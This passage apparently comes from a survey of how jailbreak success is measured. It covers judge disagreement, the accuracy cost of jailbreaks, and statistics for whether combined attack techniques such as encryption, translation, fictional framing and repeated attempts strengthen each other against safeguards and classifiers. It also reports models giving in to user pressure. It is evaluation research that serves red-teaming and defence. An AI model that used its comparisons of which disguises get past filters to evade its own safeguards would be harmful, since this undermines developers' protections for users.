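The students found that nesting the rewritten request in a template worked 5.5 points better than repeated rewriting, while the GPT-4 judge put the lead at almost 35 points. The judge also ranked the encryption attack above repeated rewriting, although the students found it only half as successful. A study relying on this judge would have concluded that heavier disguises clearly work better, which is mostly wrong by the students' ratings.

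The template attack often changed the request, for instance from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. The encryption attack required decoding that weaker models couldn't do. The judge in the last column avoids most of these errors by comparing each reply with a reference that lists what a full answer must cover. With this judge, the average success rate across all five attacks was just under 10%, close to the students' 11%. Without the reference, it was 18.5%.

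In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same drift when they rescored 11 attack methods. Success rates fell well below those originally reported for some methods, typically those that restate a request, break it into parts or optimise it repeatedly. They also tested eight existing judging methods on 330 replies that contained no standard refusal phrase. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, but a judge could score 78% by rejecting every reply, because only 73 were real successes. One judge scored 78% and found none of the 73.

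Their own judge first cuts a reply down to the parts relevant to the original request, then decides whether those parts answer it completely. It matched the human labels 97% of the time, but it had an advantage because the labels followed the criterion it was built to apply, while several of the other judges were designed for different criteria.

### How far judges disagree

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or relied on whatever the judge model classified as harmful.

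To test how much the choice of judge matters, the researchers attacked a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model by adding an optimised string to each of 520 requests. They then scored the same 1,040 replies with each of eight judges taken from the papers, and one researcher labelled every reply by hand. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

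All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, rating 918 as failed attacks and only ten as successes. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes. When success is rare, judges can disagree about most of the replies that determine the success rate even if their overall agreement is high.

Two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it marked successful requests for misinformation as failures. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference under OpenAI's classifier was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The same errors could affect which technique looks stronger if one works mostly on requests for fake news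 and another on requests about weapons.

The judges disagree partly because they measure different things. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which complied with the prompt but was unlikely to deceive anyone. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance with the instruction from harmful consequences, and recommend that researchers say how they weigh the two. Results also depend on the cut-off on a scoring scale. With one judge's scores from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. The hand labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

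Judges also do worse on replies that attacks have distorted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks and four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This result overstates how often judges err in everyday use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. That excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

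A judge's accuracy depended on the attack and the model together, which is the more important result for work on combinations. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's. Using the same judge throughout is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient, because its error rate can change with the technique. Adding judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

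Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. One of the five attacks sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply, so each harmless reply is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this attack had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A generator that tries one combination after another until the judge flags a reply has the same problem.

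The wording of a reply can change the verdict. *D-Judge* (2026), a defence that rewrites a model's replies, relies on this. Its training data consists of pairs of replies that an automatic check found equivalent in meaning but that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave different harm scores. A technique that dictates the style of the answer could therefore change its measured success rate without changing what the target reveals.

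### Convincing answers that are wrong

A reply can be relevant and sound dangerous but still be useless because it is false. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge called SEAV to catch such replies. To count as a success, a reply must be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. SEAV splits the reply into steps, checks each one by web search and works out which steps depend on others. It then scores the whole reply between 0 and 1 and counts any score above 0.25 as a success.

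The researchers collected 154 replies in which models had chosen to appear helpful while including deliberate errors. SEAV passed 42% of them, which is poor but better than the five other judging methods, which passed between 57% and 96%. Nobody checked each reply for errors, so some of the passes may have been right.

A second test used 137 ordinary how-to guides. The researchers rearranged the steps so that at least one came before a step it depended on, as if a recipe said to ice gingerbread before baking it. One judge that scores replies against a rubric changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed. SEAV changed its verdict on 61%, but on only 10% when the new order still worked.

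Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of them on three benchmarks, and none of the 77 on the fourth. No third party checked whether SEAV or the original labels were correct, and the samples were small, at 49 to 77 replies each. For some requests, such as those about biological weapons, any answer short of a refusal is a safety failure, so a test of correctness would understate the risk. The researchers therefore offer SEAV as an addition to other judges, not a replacement.

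Checking facts with SEAV is also expensive, at about $200 per thousand replies. Bugnot and colleagues tested 132 ordered pairs of techniques on 520 requests and three models, which produced 205,920 replies. Judging them all with SEAV would cost about $41,000.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the difficulty of checking harmful answers by using questions with known ones. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

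$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

*BaseUtil* is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. *JailUtil* is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. The jailbreak tax is the relative drop from *BaseUtil* to *JailUtil*, so if accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The tax reached 92% for some attacks and was close to zero for others. It tended to be highest for attacks that had a language model rewrite the prompt, and it was low for attacks that filled the prompt with example dialogues. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters had about the same tax as smaller models.

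When an attack makes a model's answers less accurate, the result of a comparison can depend on whether the judge checks correctness. Suppose a single technique gets answers to 40% of questions, and 90% of those answers are correct. A combination of techniques gets answers to 60%, but only half are correct. The combination wins by 60% to 40% if the judge counts all answers, but loses by 30% to 36% if the judge counts only correct ones.

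That reversal has become less likely with stronger models, at least for some attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, some using a single technique and others combining several, on five of Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

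Some loss remained, and it was greater for attacks that added more text to the prompt. It was also greater for questions that required reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding set) than for those that mainly required recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%. But one attack using an automatically optimised prefix reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and got past Anthropic's deployed safety classifiers at least 92% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

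The two studies disagree about whether capability helps, but they tested different kinds of attack. The newer study's jailbreaks all apply a fixed template or code to the question, and none has a language model reword it. In the older study, rewording caused many of the largest losses. Greater capability helps a model decode a harder cipher but not answer a question that rewording has removed. The part of the tax from decoding should therefore keep shrinking, while the part from changing the request may not. Both studies used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and the newer one covers a single family of models.

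### How judge error can hide a gain

Suppose one technique really succeeds on 10% of requests and a combination of techniques on 20%. The judge flags 2.3% of harmless replies and misses 23.6% of the target's real failures, as the judge did in a very large test of technique combinations. Suppose also that the combination makes the target encode its reply, and that the judge then misses 50% of real failures, a figure assumed for illustration.

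If *p* is the true success rate, *m* the share of real failures that the judge misses and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

| | True rate | Real failures caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single technique | 10% | 7.6% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Combination | 20% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 11.8% |

A real gain of ten points is measured as a gain of two, mostly because the judge's miss rate changes. If the judge had missed the same 23.6% of real failures for the combination, the measured rate would have been 17.1% and the measured gain about seven points.

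Judge error can also produce an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose the single technique and the combination both succeed on 10% of requests, but the combination tends to change the subject, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its harmless replies. With the original miss rate, the combination's measured success rate would be 21.1%, more than twice that of the single technique. The 15% is again an assumption, but Liu and colleagues found much larger errors of this kind for heavily disguised requests.

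The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies a measured rate by the share of the judge's flags that are right. This removes false alarms but can't restore the failures that the judge missed. In the first example, it would give 7.6% and 10.0%, so most of the gain would still be hidden. Recovering the true rate requires both kinds of error:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

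With the correct miss rate of 50%, the estimated failure rate for the combination is 20%. With the ordinary miss rate of 23.6%, it is only 13%. A tester therefore needs to estimate the miss rate separately for the combination, by having people label some of the replies that the judge called harmless. This takes a lot of labelling, because a random sample of 100 replies would contain only about 20 real failures, and an estimate based on 20 cases would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

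### Scoring several harms at once

Even a perfect yes-or-no judge doesn't record how serious a reply is or what kind of harm it contains. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, kept this information by giving every prompt and reply separate severity scores for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts to cover the categories and levels, and scored each prompt and its reply independently. The replies came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters turned off.

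A yes-or-no score would show only that 141 of the replies, or 11%, were harmful. The severity scores also show that 95 of these were low severity, 39 medium and seven high. The highest severity score in the reply was lower than the highest in its prompt in 61% of cases, the same in 36% and higher in 3%. Most of the unchanged cases were safe prompts with safe replies.

The 3% comes to 40 cases, and 32 of them began with a prompt that scored zero in every category. In those cases the model added harmful detail that nobody asked for, so a filter that checked only prompts would have missed all 32. In the other eight, the prompt was already harmful, and the model gave a relevant answer that was more harmful than the prompt.

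When a prompt contained sexual content, the reply did too in 25% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three categories. Violence more often appeared unprompted, with 42% of violent replies following prompts that contained no violence. The prompts were designed for coverage, so these figures don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

Taking the highest score in each vector loses some of this detail again. If a prompt scores 2 for violence and the reply scores 1 for self-harm, the highest score falls, but a new kind of harm appears. Two techniques could have the same success rate even if one produces mild insults and the other detailed threats. A combination of techniques could also shift replies from one harm to another without changing the total. Vectors also record which harms occur in the same reply, which Perez and colleagues' separate totals could not show.

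For now, reliable vectors require human labels. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a scoring guide and compared its harm labels with those of the annotators. On prompts, GPT-5 found 92% of the harms the annotators had labelled, and 82% of its flags were right. On replies, it found 48%, and only 23% of its flags were right. Adding examples from the labelled data didn't close the gap. Nearly half of the errors on replies involved educational or explanatory text, which can discuss a harm at length without encouraging it.

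## Measuring whether two techniques strengthen or weaken each other

Suppose a tester sends the same harmful requests to a model in four versions: plain, with technique A, with technique B, and with both. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 12% |
| With A | 10% | 30% |

The combination clearly works better than either technique alone. But whether A and B strengthen each other depends on what success rate the tester would expect if they didn't, and there are several reasonable ways to calculate that rate.

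The most lenient rule sets the expected success rate of the combination at that of the better technique, 12%. The additive rule adds each technique's gain to the plain rate, which gives 2 + 8 + 10 = 20%. Another rule multiplies odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A multiplies the plain odds by 5.4 and B by 6.7, so together they should raise the odds from 2/98 to about 0.74, a success rate of 43%. A tester could also multiply the rates themselves. A makes success five times as likely and B six times, so the combination should succeed 30 times as often as the plain request, or 60% of the time.

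| Rule | Expected rate | Measured rate minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two | 12% | +18 points |
| Additive | 20% | +10 points |
| Independence, 1 − (0.90 × 0.88) | 21% | +9 points |
| Multiplied odds | 43% | −13 points |
| Multiplied rates | 60% | −30 points |

The same four numbers show synergy under three rules and interference under the other two.

Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for a long time, because some clinical trials give patients one treatment, another, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction on three scales. If *p*<sub>11</sub> is the success rate with both techniques, *p*<sub>10</sub> and *p*<sub>01</sub> are the rates with one, and *p*<sub>00</sub> is the plain rate, then

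$$I_{\text{additive}} = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

$$I_{\text{rates}} = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} \qquad\qquad I_{\text{odds}} = \frac{\mathrm{OR}_{11}}{\mathrm{OR}_{10}\,\mathrm{OR}_{01}}$$

Each OR is an odds ratio, the odds in that cell divided by the plain odds. No interaction means 0 on the additive scale and 1 on the other two. The invented example gives +0.10, 0.50 and 0.58. Walter and Belo point out that if there is no interaction on one scale, there is one on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also notes that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on at least one scale. A claim that two techniques "interact" therefore means little unless the tester names the scale.

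### Choosing a rule

The success rate to expect from combining two techniques depends on how the target's defences work. Suppose the bakery's chatbot has two checks, a filter on incoming messages and the model's own decision to answer. A plain request for the spice mix gets past the filter 16% of the time, and the model answers 12.5% of the requests it receives, so 2% succeed. Technique A raises the filter pass rate to 80%, and technique B raises the model's answer rate to 75%. Alone, they succeed 10% and 12% of the time. Together they should succeed 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time if neither affects the other. If the tester measures 30%, the techniques are weakening each other, perhaps because the disguise that gets past the filter also makes the request harder for the model to understand.

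Now suppose that the two techniques work in separate ways, and that the attack succeeds if either one works. Then the independence rule applies, and 30% is more than the tester should expect. This case resembles Wei and colleagues' account of refusal, in which a model answers a harmful request if it either fails to recognise the harm or puts obedience first.

Testers rarely know the mechanism, so they may do better to choose the rule that suits their purpose. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends the additive scale for public health and the multiplicative one for mechanisms that work in stages. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how many extra harmful replies a combination causes should use the additive rule.

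Some results don't depend on this choice. If technique B raises the success rate without A but lowers it with A, every rule that compares the four cells shows interference, because stretching or squeezing the scale can't remove a reversal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes whose effect reverses between environments. The clearest case of synergy is a technique that does nothing alone but makes another one work better. If A alone leaves the success rate unchanged, the additive rule and both multiplying rules predict that A and B together will succeed as often as B alone, so all three give the same answer about whether the combination did better.

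An attacker can also try the techniques one after the other. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three persuasive framings on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. In a single round, they succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%, almost exactly the rate expected if their successes were independent. A combined prompt that succeeded on 35% would do much better than any single framing, but an attacker with three attempts would succeed more often by trying each framing separately. In the invented example, trying A and B separately can succeed on at most 22% of requests, so the combination, at 30%, has a higher success rate than separate attempts can reach.

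The multiplying rules depend heavily on the plain rate. If the plain rate were 4% instead of 2%, the multiplied-odds prediction would fall from 43% to 27%, and the result would look like synergy instead of interference. In a sample of 100 requests, 2% and 4% differ by two replies, a difference that chance or a couple of judge errors could easily produce.

### Every pair of twelve techniques

Bugnot and colleagues applied the most lenient of these rules to all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple techniques, including translation, encryption, role-play and fictional framing. A language model carries out each rewrite, and order matters because the second rewrite works on the output of the first. The researchers applied every pair to the 520 requests in AdvBench and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. The procedure never adapts to the target's replies, so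 adaptation doesn't confound the comparison between pairs.

The second rewrite can undo the first. If a program translates a request into Welsh and then paraphrases it in English, the final prompt contains only a paraphrase. The researchers therefore require completeness, meaning that both techniques have left a trace in the final prompt *p*:

$$\mathrm{COMPLETE}(p) = \mathrm{pers}_1(p) \wedge \mathrm{pers}_2(p)$$

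Here pers<sub>i</sub> is true if a classifier detects technique *i* in the prompt, and ∧ means "and". On 266 hand-labelled prompts, these classifiers were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors are independent, at least one of the two classifiers is wrong on about 16% of prompts.

The other requirement is validity. A pair is valid against target *T* if it has a higher attack success rate than either technique alone:

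$$\mathrm{ASR}_T(M_1 \circ M_2) > \max\big(\mathrm{ASR}_T(M_1),\ \mathrm{ASR}_T(M_2)\big)$$

*M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the two techniques, and the small circle means they are chained together. In the final test, the researchers calculate the pair's rate on only the complete prompts and compare it with each technique's rate alone on all 520 requests.

Most of the single techniques were weak. The table shows six of the twelve.

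| Technique alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False premises | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Altered characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing accounts for much of the average. Without it, the other eleven average 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

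When the first technique altered characters, most pairs produced no complete prompts because the next rewrite lost the alterations. False premises survived rewriting much more often, and pairs containing them produced complete prompts for about 420 of the 520 requests on average. To avoid judging a pair on a handful of prompts, the researchers dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median for that target (134 for DeepSeek). About half of the pairs remained.

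Depending on the target, roughly 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) passed both tests. About half the pairs had already dropped out, so this is 10% to 28% of those whose success rates the researchers compared. No pair improved on both of its parts for all three targets. For example, adding sample dialogues after false premises, faulty reasoning or translation worked on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

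Prompts that kept both techniques intact could still fail. Pairs that combined an instruction to ignore earlier instructions with translation, paraphrase, encryption or altered characters averaged 338 complete prompts, but only 0.76% of those prompts succeeded.

### How far to trust the pair results

The finding that most pairs don't help is more reliable than the finding that some do. On DeepSeek, false premises succeed on 16.3% of requests and faulty reasoning on 14.4%, so the pair passes the validity test with any rate above 16.3%. The independence rule predicts 28%, so a pair that reached 20% would count as synergy in this study but as interference under that rule. A pair that can't beat the better of its two techniques would normally fail the stricter rules too. The additive prediction can't be calculated because the table of single techniques has no row for the plain requests.

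The validity test also has no significance test, so any excess counts, however small. With 134 prompts and a success rate of 15%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{134}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points. A pair that scores 15% against a best part of 13% may have no advantage at all. If the second technique in a pair did nothing, the pair would pass nearly half the time by luck. The problem is worst for the weakest techniques. Altered characters never succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, and neither did the instruction to disregard earlier instructions. For a pair of techniques that both score zero, a single success, or a single mistake by the judge, is enough to pass.

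The pair and the single techniques are also tested on different requests. Suppose false premises succeed on 10% of all 520 requests but on 20% of the 134 for which a pair is complete, perhaps because those requests are milder and easier to rewrite. If the pair succeeds on 18% of the 134, it passes because 18% is above 10%, even though false premises alone succeeded on 20% of the same requests. The bias could go the other way if the complete prompts come from harder requests. Bugnot and colleagues recognise that differences in completeness can bias the comparison, but dropping the pairs with few complete prompts only reduces the noise. Recalculating each single technique's rate on the same 134 requests would remove the mismatch without new queries.

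The paper's account of fictional framing is inconsistent. The discussion presents fictional framing followed by false premises as an example of synergy, but in the results, chains that begin or end with fictional framing generally do worse than fictional framing alone. One table also marks false premises followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three targets, which contradicts the finding that no pair gains on all three. The table probably compares the pair only with its first technique. False premises alone succeed on 9% to 16% of requests, so adding fictional framing, which succeeds on 47% to 70%, will easily beat that. The researchers' definition requires a pair to beat both of its techniques alone, so the results section is the better guide, and fictional framing is a strong technique that the others tend to weaken.

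Some of the interference may come from how the program assembles the prompt rather than from the target's safety training. A second rewrite can erase the first, where a more careful writer could keep both techniques. The completeness check removes the worst cases, but a prompt can show traces of two techniques and still be incoherent. The study therefore describes the effect of chaining techniques mechanically, which its researchers regard as a lower bound on the threat.

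They also chose their targets partly to avoid the strong safeguards of newer systems, so that weak techniques would have a measurable effect. By late 2026 all three models are several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Mixed results for pairs aren't limited to these models or techniques, though, since Yang and colleagues also found that pairing cognitive biases helped in some cases and hurt in others.

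### Testing every combination of factors

The invented table at the start of this section is the simplest factorial design, an experiment that tries every combination of the factors it studies. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that such a design can estimate both the average effect of each factor and how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. Its experiment has three factors with three settings each, which makes 27 conditions. The paper defines the interaction of all three as the measured result minus the baseline and the three separate effects. This remainder could come from one pair that clashes or from something that happens only when all three are present. The conditions with two factors are needed to distinguish these.

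Changing one factor at a time requires testing fewer conditions but can miss interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that if two components help only in combination, adding either one alone shows no benefit. Conversely, removing either one from a finished prompt destroys the whole effect, so each looks essential by itself. That study had four factors and used eight of the 16 possible conditions, chosen so that no factor's average effect gets mixed up with an interaction between two factors. This design works well for finding which components matter but poorly for studying coupled flaws, because the eight conditions can't distinguish the interaction of one pair of factors from that of the other two.

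### Two security prompts that work against each other

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran a complete two-by-two experiment on phishing defense. The models acted as email assistants that decided whether to follow or block the links in each message. The system prompt (the deployer's standing instruction) and the user prompt (sent with each email) were each either neutral or focused on security. The outcome is recall, the share of phishing emails that the assistant blocked, so higher is better.

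| Which prompts focused on security | Recall, Gemini 3 Flash | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| Only the user prompt | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Only the system prompt | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |

The additive interaction for Gemini 3 Flash is

$$85.7 - 98.5 - 67.4 + 52.8 = -27.4 \text{ points}$$

and the same sum for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives −30.7 points. Part of this is an effect of the scale. The additive rule predicts 52.8 + 45.7 + 14.6 = 113.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is impossible. Even perfect recall would have produced an interaction of −13.1 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prediction is 123.8%, so the ceiling at 100% accounts for 23.8 of the 30.7 points.

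The two prompts still interfere with each other, because the user prompt's effect reverses depending on the system prompt. On Gemini 3 Flash, the security-focused user prompt raises recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt is neutral and lowers it by 12.8 points when the system prompt is also about security. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding changes are a rise of 26.0 points and a drop of 4.7 points. Multiplying the odds, which can never predict more than 100%, gives an expected recall of about 99% for both models, well above what Litvak measured.

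The reversal also undermines one of Litvak's conclusions. On Gemini 3 Flash, the user prompt changes recall by an average of only 0.9 points across the two system prompts, compared with 32.0 for the system prompt. Litvak takes this as a sign that the assistant's general framing matters far more than the wording of the task. But 0.9 is the average of +14.6 and −12.8, so the user prompt had a substantial effect under each system prompt, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A red-teamer who ranked techniques by their average effect across many combinations could overlook a strong one in the same way.

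Lower recall doesn't necessarily mean a worse assistant, since one that blocks every email has a recall of 100%. The table doesn't show how many legitimate emails each version blocked. In the main experiment, which covered 11 models, a system prompt that put security first let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. The drop in recall from 98.5% to 85.7% could therefore mean that the assistant blocked fewer emails of both kinds. We would need the same two-by-two table for legitimate emails to tell whether the two prompts make each other worse.

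### Pressure and the instruction to please

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a larger design, with five factors, to study how manipulation affects a model's honesty. The first factor was the system prompt, which told the model to put either the truth or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were styles of user pressure: demanding obedience, belittling the model, making approval conditional on agreement, and insisting that the model accept the user's version of reality. Each style was present or absent, giving 2 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 32 versions of each prompt. They tested six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They measured how often the model answered correctly and, when the user suggested a wrong answer, how often the model accepted it.

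With this many cells, subtracting one from another becomes unwieldy, so the researchers fitted a regression for each model and outcome:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k D_k + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_{Sk}\,S D_k$$

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, such as giving in. *S* is +1 if the system prompt favours pleasing the user and −1 if it favours the truth. *D<sub>k</sub>* is +1 if style *k* is present and −1 if it is absent. The coefficient *β<sub>k</sub>* measures the average effect of style *k*, and *β<sub>Sk</sub>* measures how much that effect depends on the system prompt. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the interactions measure departures from the multiplied-odds rule.

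Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the interaction works. For insisting on the user's version of reality, the average coefficient for giving in is 0.103, which isn't statistically significant, and the interaction coefficient is −0.537, which is. Turning a style on moves *D<sub>k</sub>* from −1 to +1, so it multiplies the odds by

$$e^{\,2(\beta_k + \beta_{Sk}S)}$$

The pressure multiplies the odds of giving in by *e*<sup>1.28</sup>, or about 3.6, when the system prompt favours the truth. When the system prompt favours pleasing the user, the same pressure multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>−0.87</sup>, which cuts them by more than half. As with Litvak's user prompt, the average effect is small because two large effects in opposite directions mostly cancel out. An and colleagues suggest that the model may have an implicit moderation that holds it back under manipulation, but the regression can't test that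 explanation.

On GPT-5, by contrast, the same style of pressure multiplied the odds of giving in by about 109, averaged over the system prompts, and its interaction with the system prompt was small by comparison. For three open Qwen3 models, none of the interactions for giving in was statistically significant. Even the direction of an effect could change between models, as demanding obedience made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely to give in but GPT-5 and the open Qwen3 models more likely. These differences fit the finding by Bugnot and colleagues that successful pairs rarely carry over from one model to another.

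The regression's five factors form ten pairs, but it has terms only for the four that join the system prompt with a style. It omits the six that join two styles, such as belittling the model while demanding obedience. Those six are the most relevant to combination attacks, and the 32 versions contain the data to estimate them all. The study also measures wrong answers to harmless questions, so it is better evidence for the method than for how jailbreak techniques combine.

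### When one cell is missing

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to jailbreaking in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They tested seven small open models, switching three parts of the prompt on and off: a safety instruction, a template that dictates how the reply should open, and an attack such as an encoding. They used significance tests to compare the resulting success rates in pairs, but didn't estimate any interactions.

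Their tables still show one. With the safety instruction present, one version of Mistral 7B complied with 85.2% of requests that used both the encoding and the template, 22.9% that used the template alone, and none that used the encoding alone. These comparisons omit the rate with neither technique, but the additive prediction subtracts that rate from the sum of the two single-technique rates, so the prediction can't exceed 22.9%. The combined rate is therefore at least 62 points higher than predicted. The encoding also produced no compliance by itself, and this kind of synergy is the hardest to explain away by changing the prediction rule.

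The guaranteed excess is much smaller, between 5 and 13 points, when Llama Guard is the judge. Under Llama Guard, the combination scored 61% in one table and 69% in another, the template alone scored 56%, and the encoding alone still scored zero. The two judges disagreed most about the replies to the template alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that when a judge's error rates vary by attack, even the ranking of attacks can change.

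Combining techniques could also weaken an attack in this study. On a version of the model Zephyr, adding the encoding to the template reduced the success rate from 20% to 12%.

### Keeping the number of attempts equal

A comparison can also go wrong if the attacker gets more attempts with the combination than with its parts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a defence that asks the model to check each request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, an encoding succeeded on 4.7% of requests with one attempt each, and random character changes succeeded on 3.0% with 100 attempts each. The encoding with 100 attempts succeeded on 67%, which they describe as nine times the sum of the parts.

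Much of that 67% comes from repeated attempts. The researchers sent a single encoded prompt 100 times, and even a weak technique will often succeed eventually if the model's replies vary. The result is a good reason to worry about persistent attackers, but it isn't evidence that two ways of rewriting a prompt strengthen each other.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of that in the same paper. They varied whether they encoded the request and whether they reworded it between attempts, and gave each combination 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. This time the defence was a separate safety classifier.

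| Requests broken, out of 100 | Same wording each time | New wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 5 | 52 |
| Encoded | 13 | 57 |

The additive prediction for the last cell is 13 + 52 − 5 = 60, and the measured result is 57. With equal attempts, the two techniques show almost no interaction on this scale. Rewording accounts for nearly all of the combined effect, and adding the encoding to it gains five requests, with a 95% interval from a loss of eight to a gain of 17.

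Against the self-checking defence, the encoding had the larger effect instead, raising the number of broken requests from 7 to 67 with the wording unchanged. Rewording the encoded requests raised it to 74. The researchers didn't test rewording without the encoding against this defence, so nobody can calculate the interaction. The two defences fail to different techniques, so even a correct measurement of how two techniques combine applies only to the defence tested.

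### How many requests an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than the effect of a single technique because it carries the sampling error of four success rates instead of two. In the invented example, with 100 requests in each cell, the effect of technique A is 8 points with a standard error of 3.3. The additive interaction is 10 points with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02(0.98) + 0.10(0.90) + 0.12(0.88) + 0.30(0.70)}{100}} \approx 0.065$$

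or 6.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +23, so the tester can't rule out that the techniques merely add up.

The tester would need about 330 requests in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points. An interaction of 5 points would take about 1,260, more than twice as many as AdvBench or HarmBench contains. These figures treat the four cells as separate samples. Using the same requests in every cell and analysing them as matched sets usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are hard with any technique and that difficulty largely cancels out. Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals this way, and An and colleagues adjusted theirs for repeated use of the same questions.

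Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on attacks and safety evaluation and found that only about 10% analyzed success rates statistically. Clinical researchers also have difficulty measuring interactions, even with much more practice. Walter and Belo cite a review of 44 two-by-two trials, only 18% of which set out mainly to study interactions, and note that such trials often have too few patients to detect one.

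Testing many pairs adds another source of error. Twelve techniques form 66 pairs if order doesn't matter. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about three of them would appear to interact even if none did, and the largest measured interactions would tend to be overestimates. A tester can guard against this by using one set of requests to find promising pairs and a fresh set to measure them.

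## Testing a very large number of combinations

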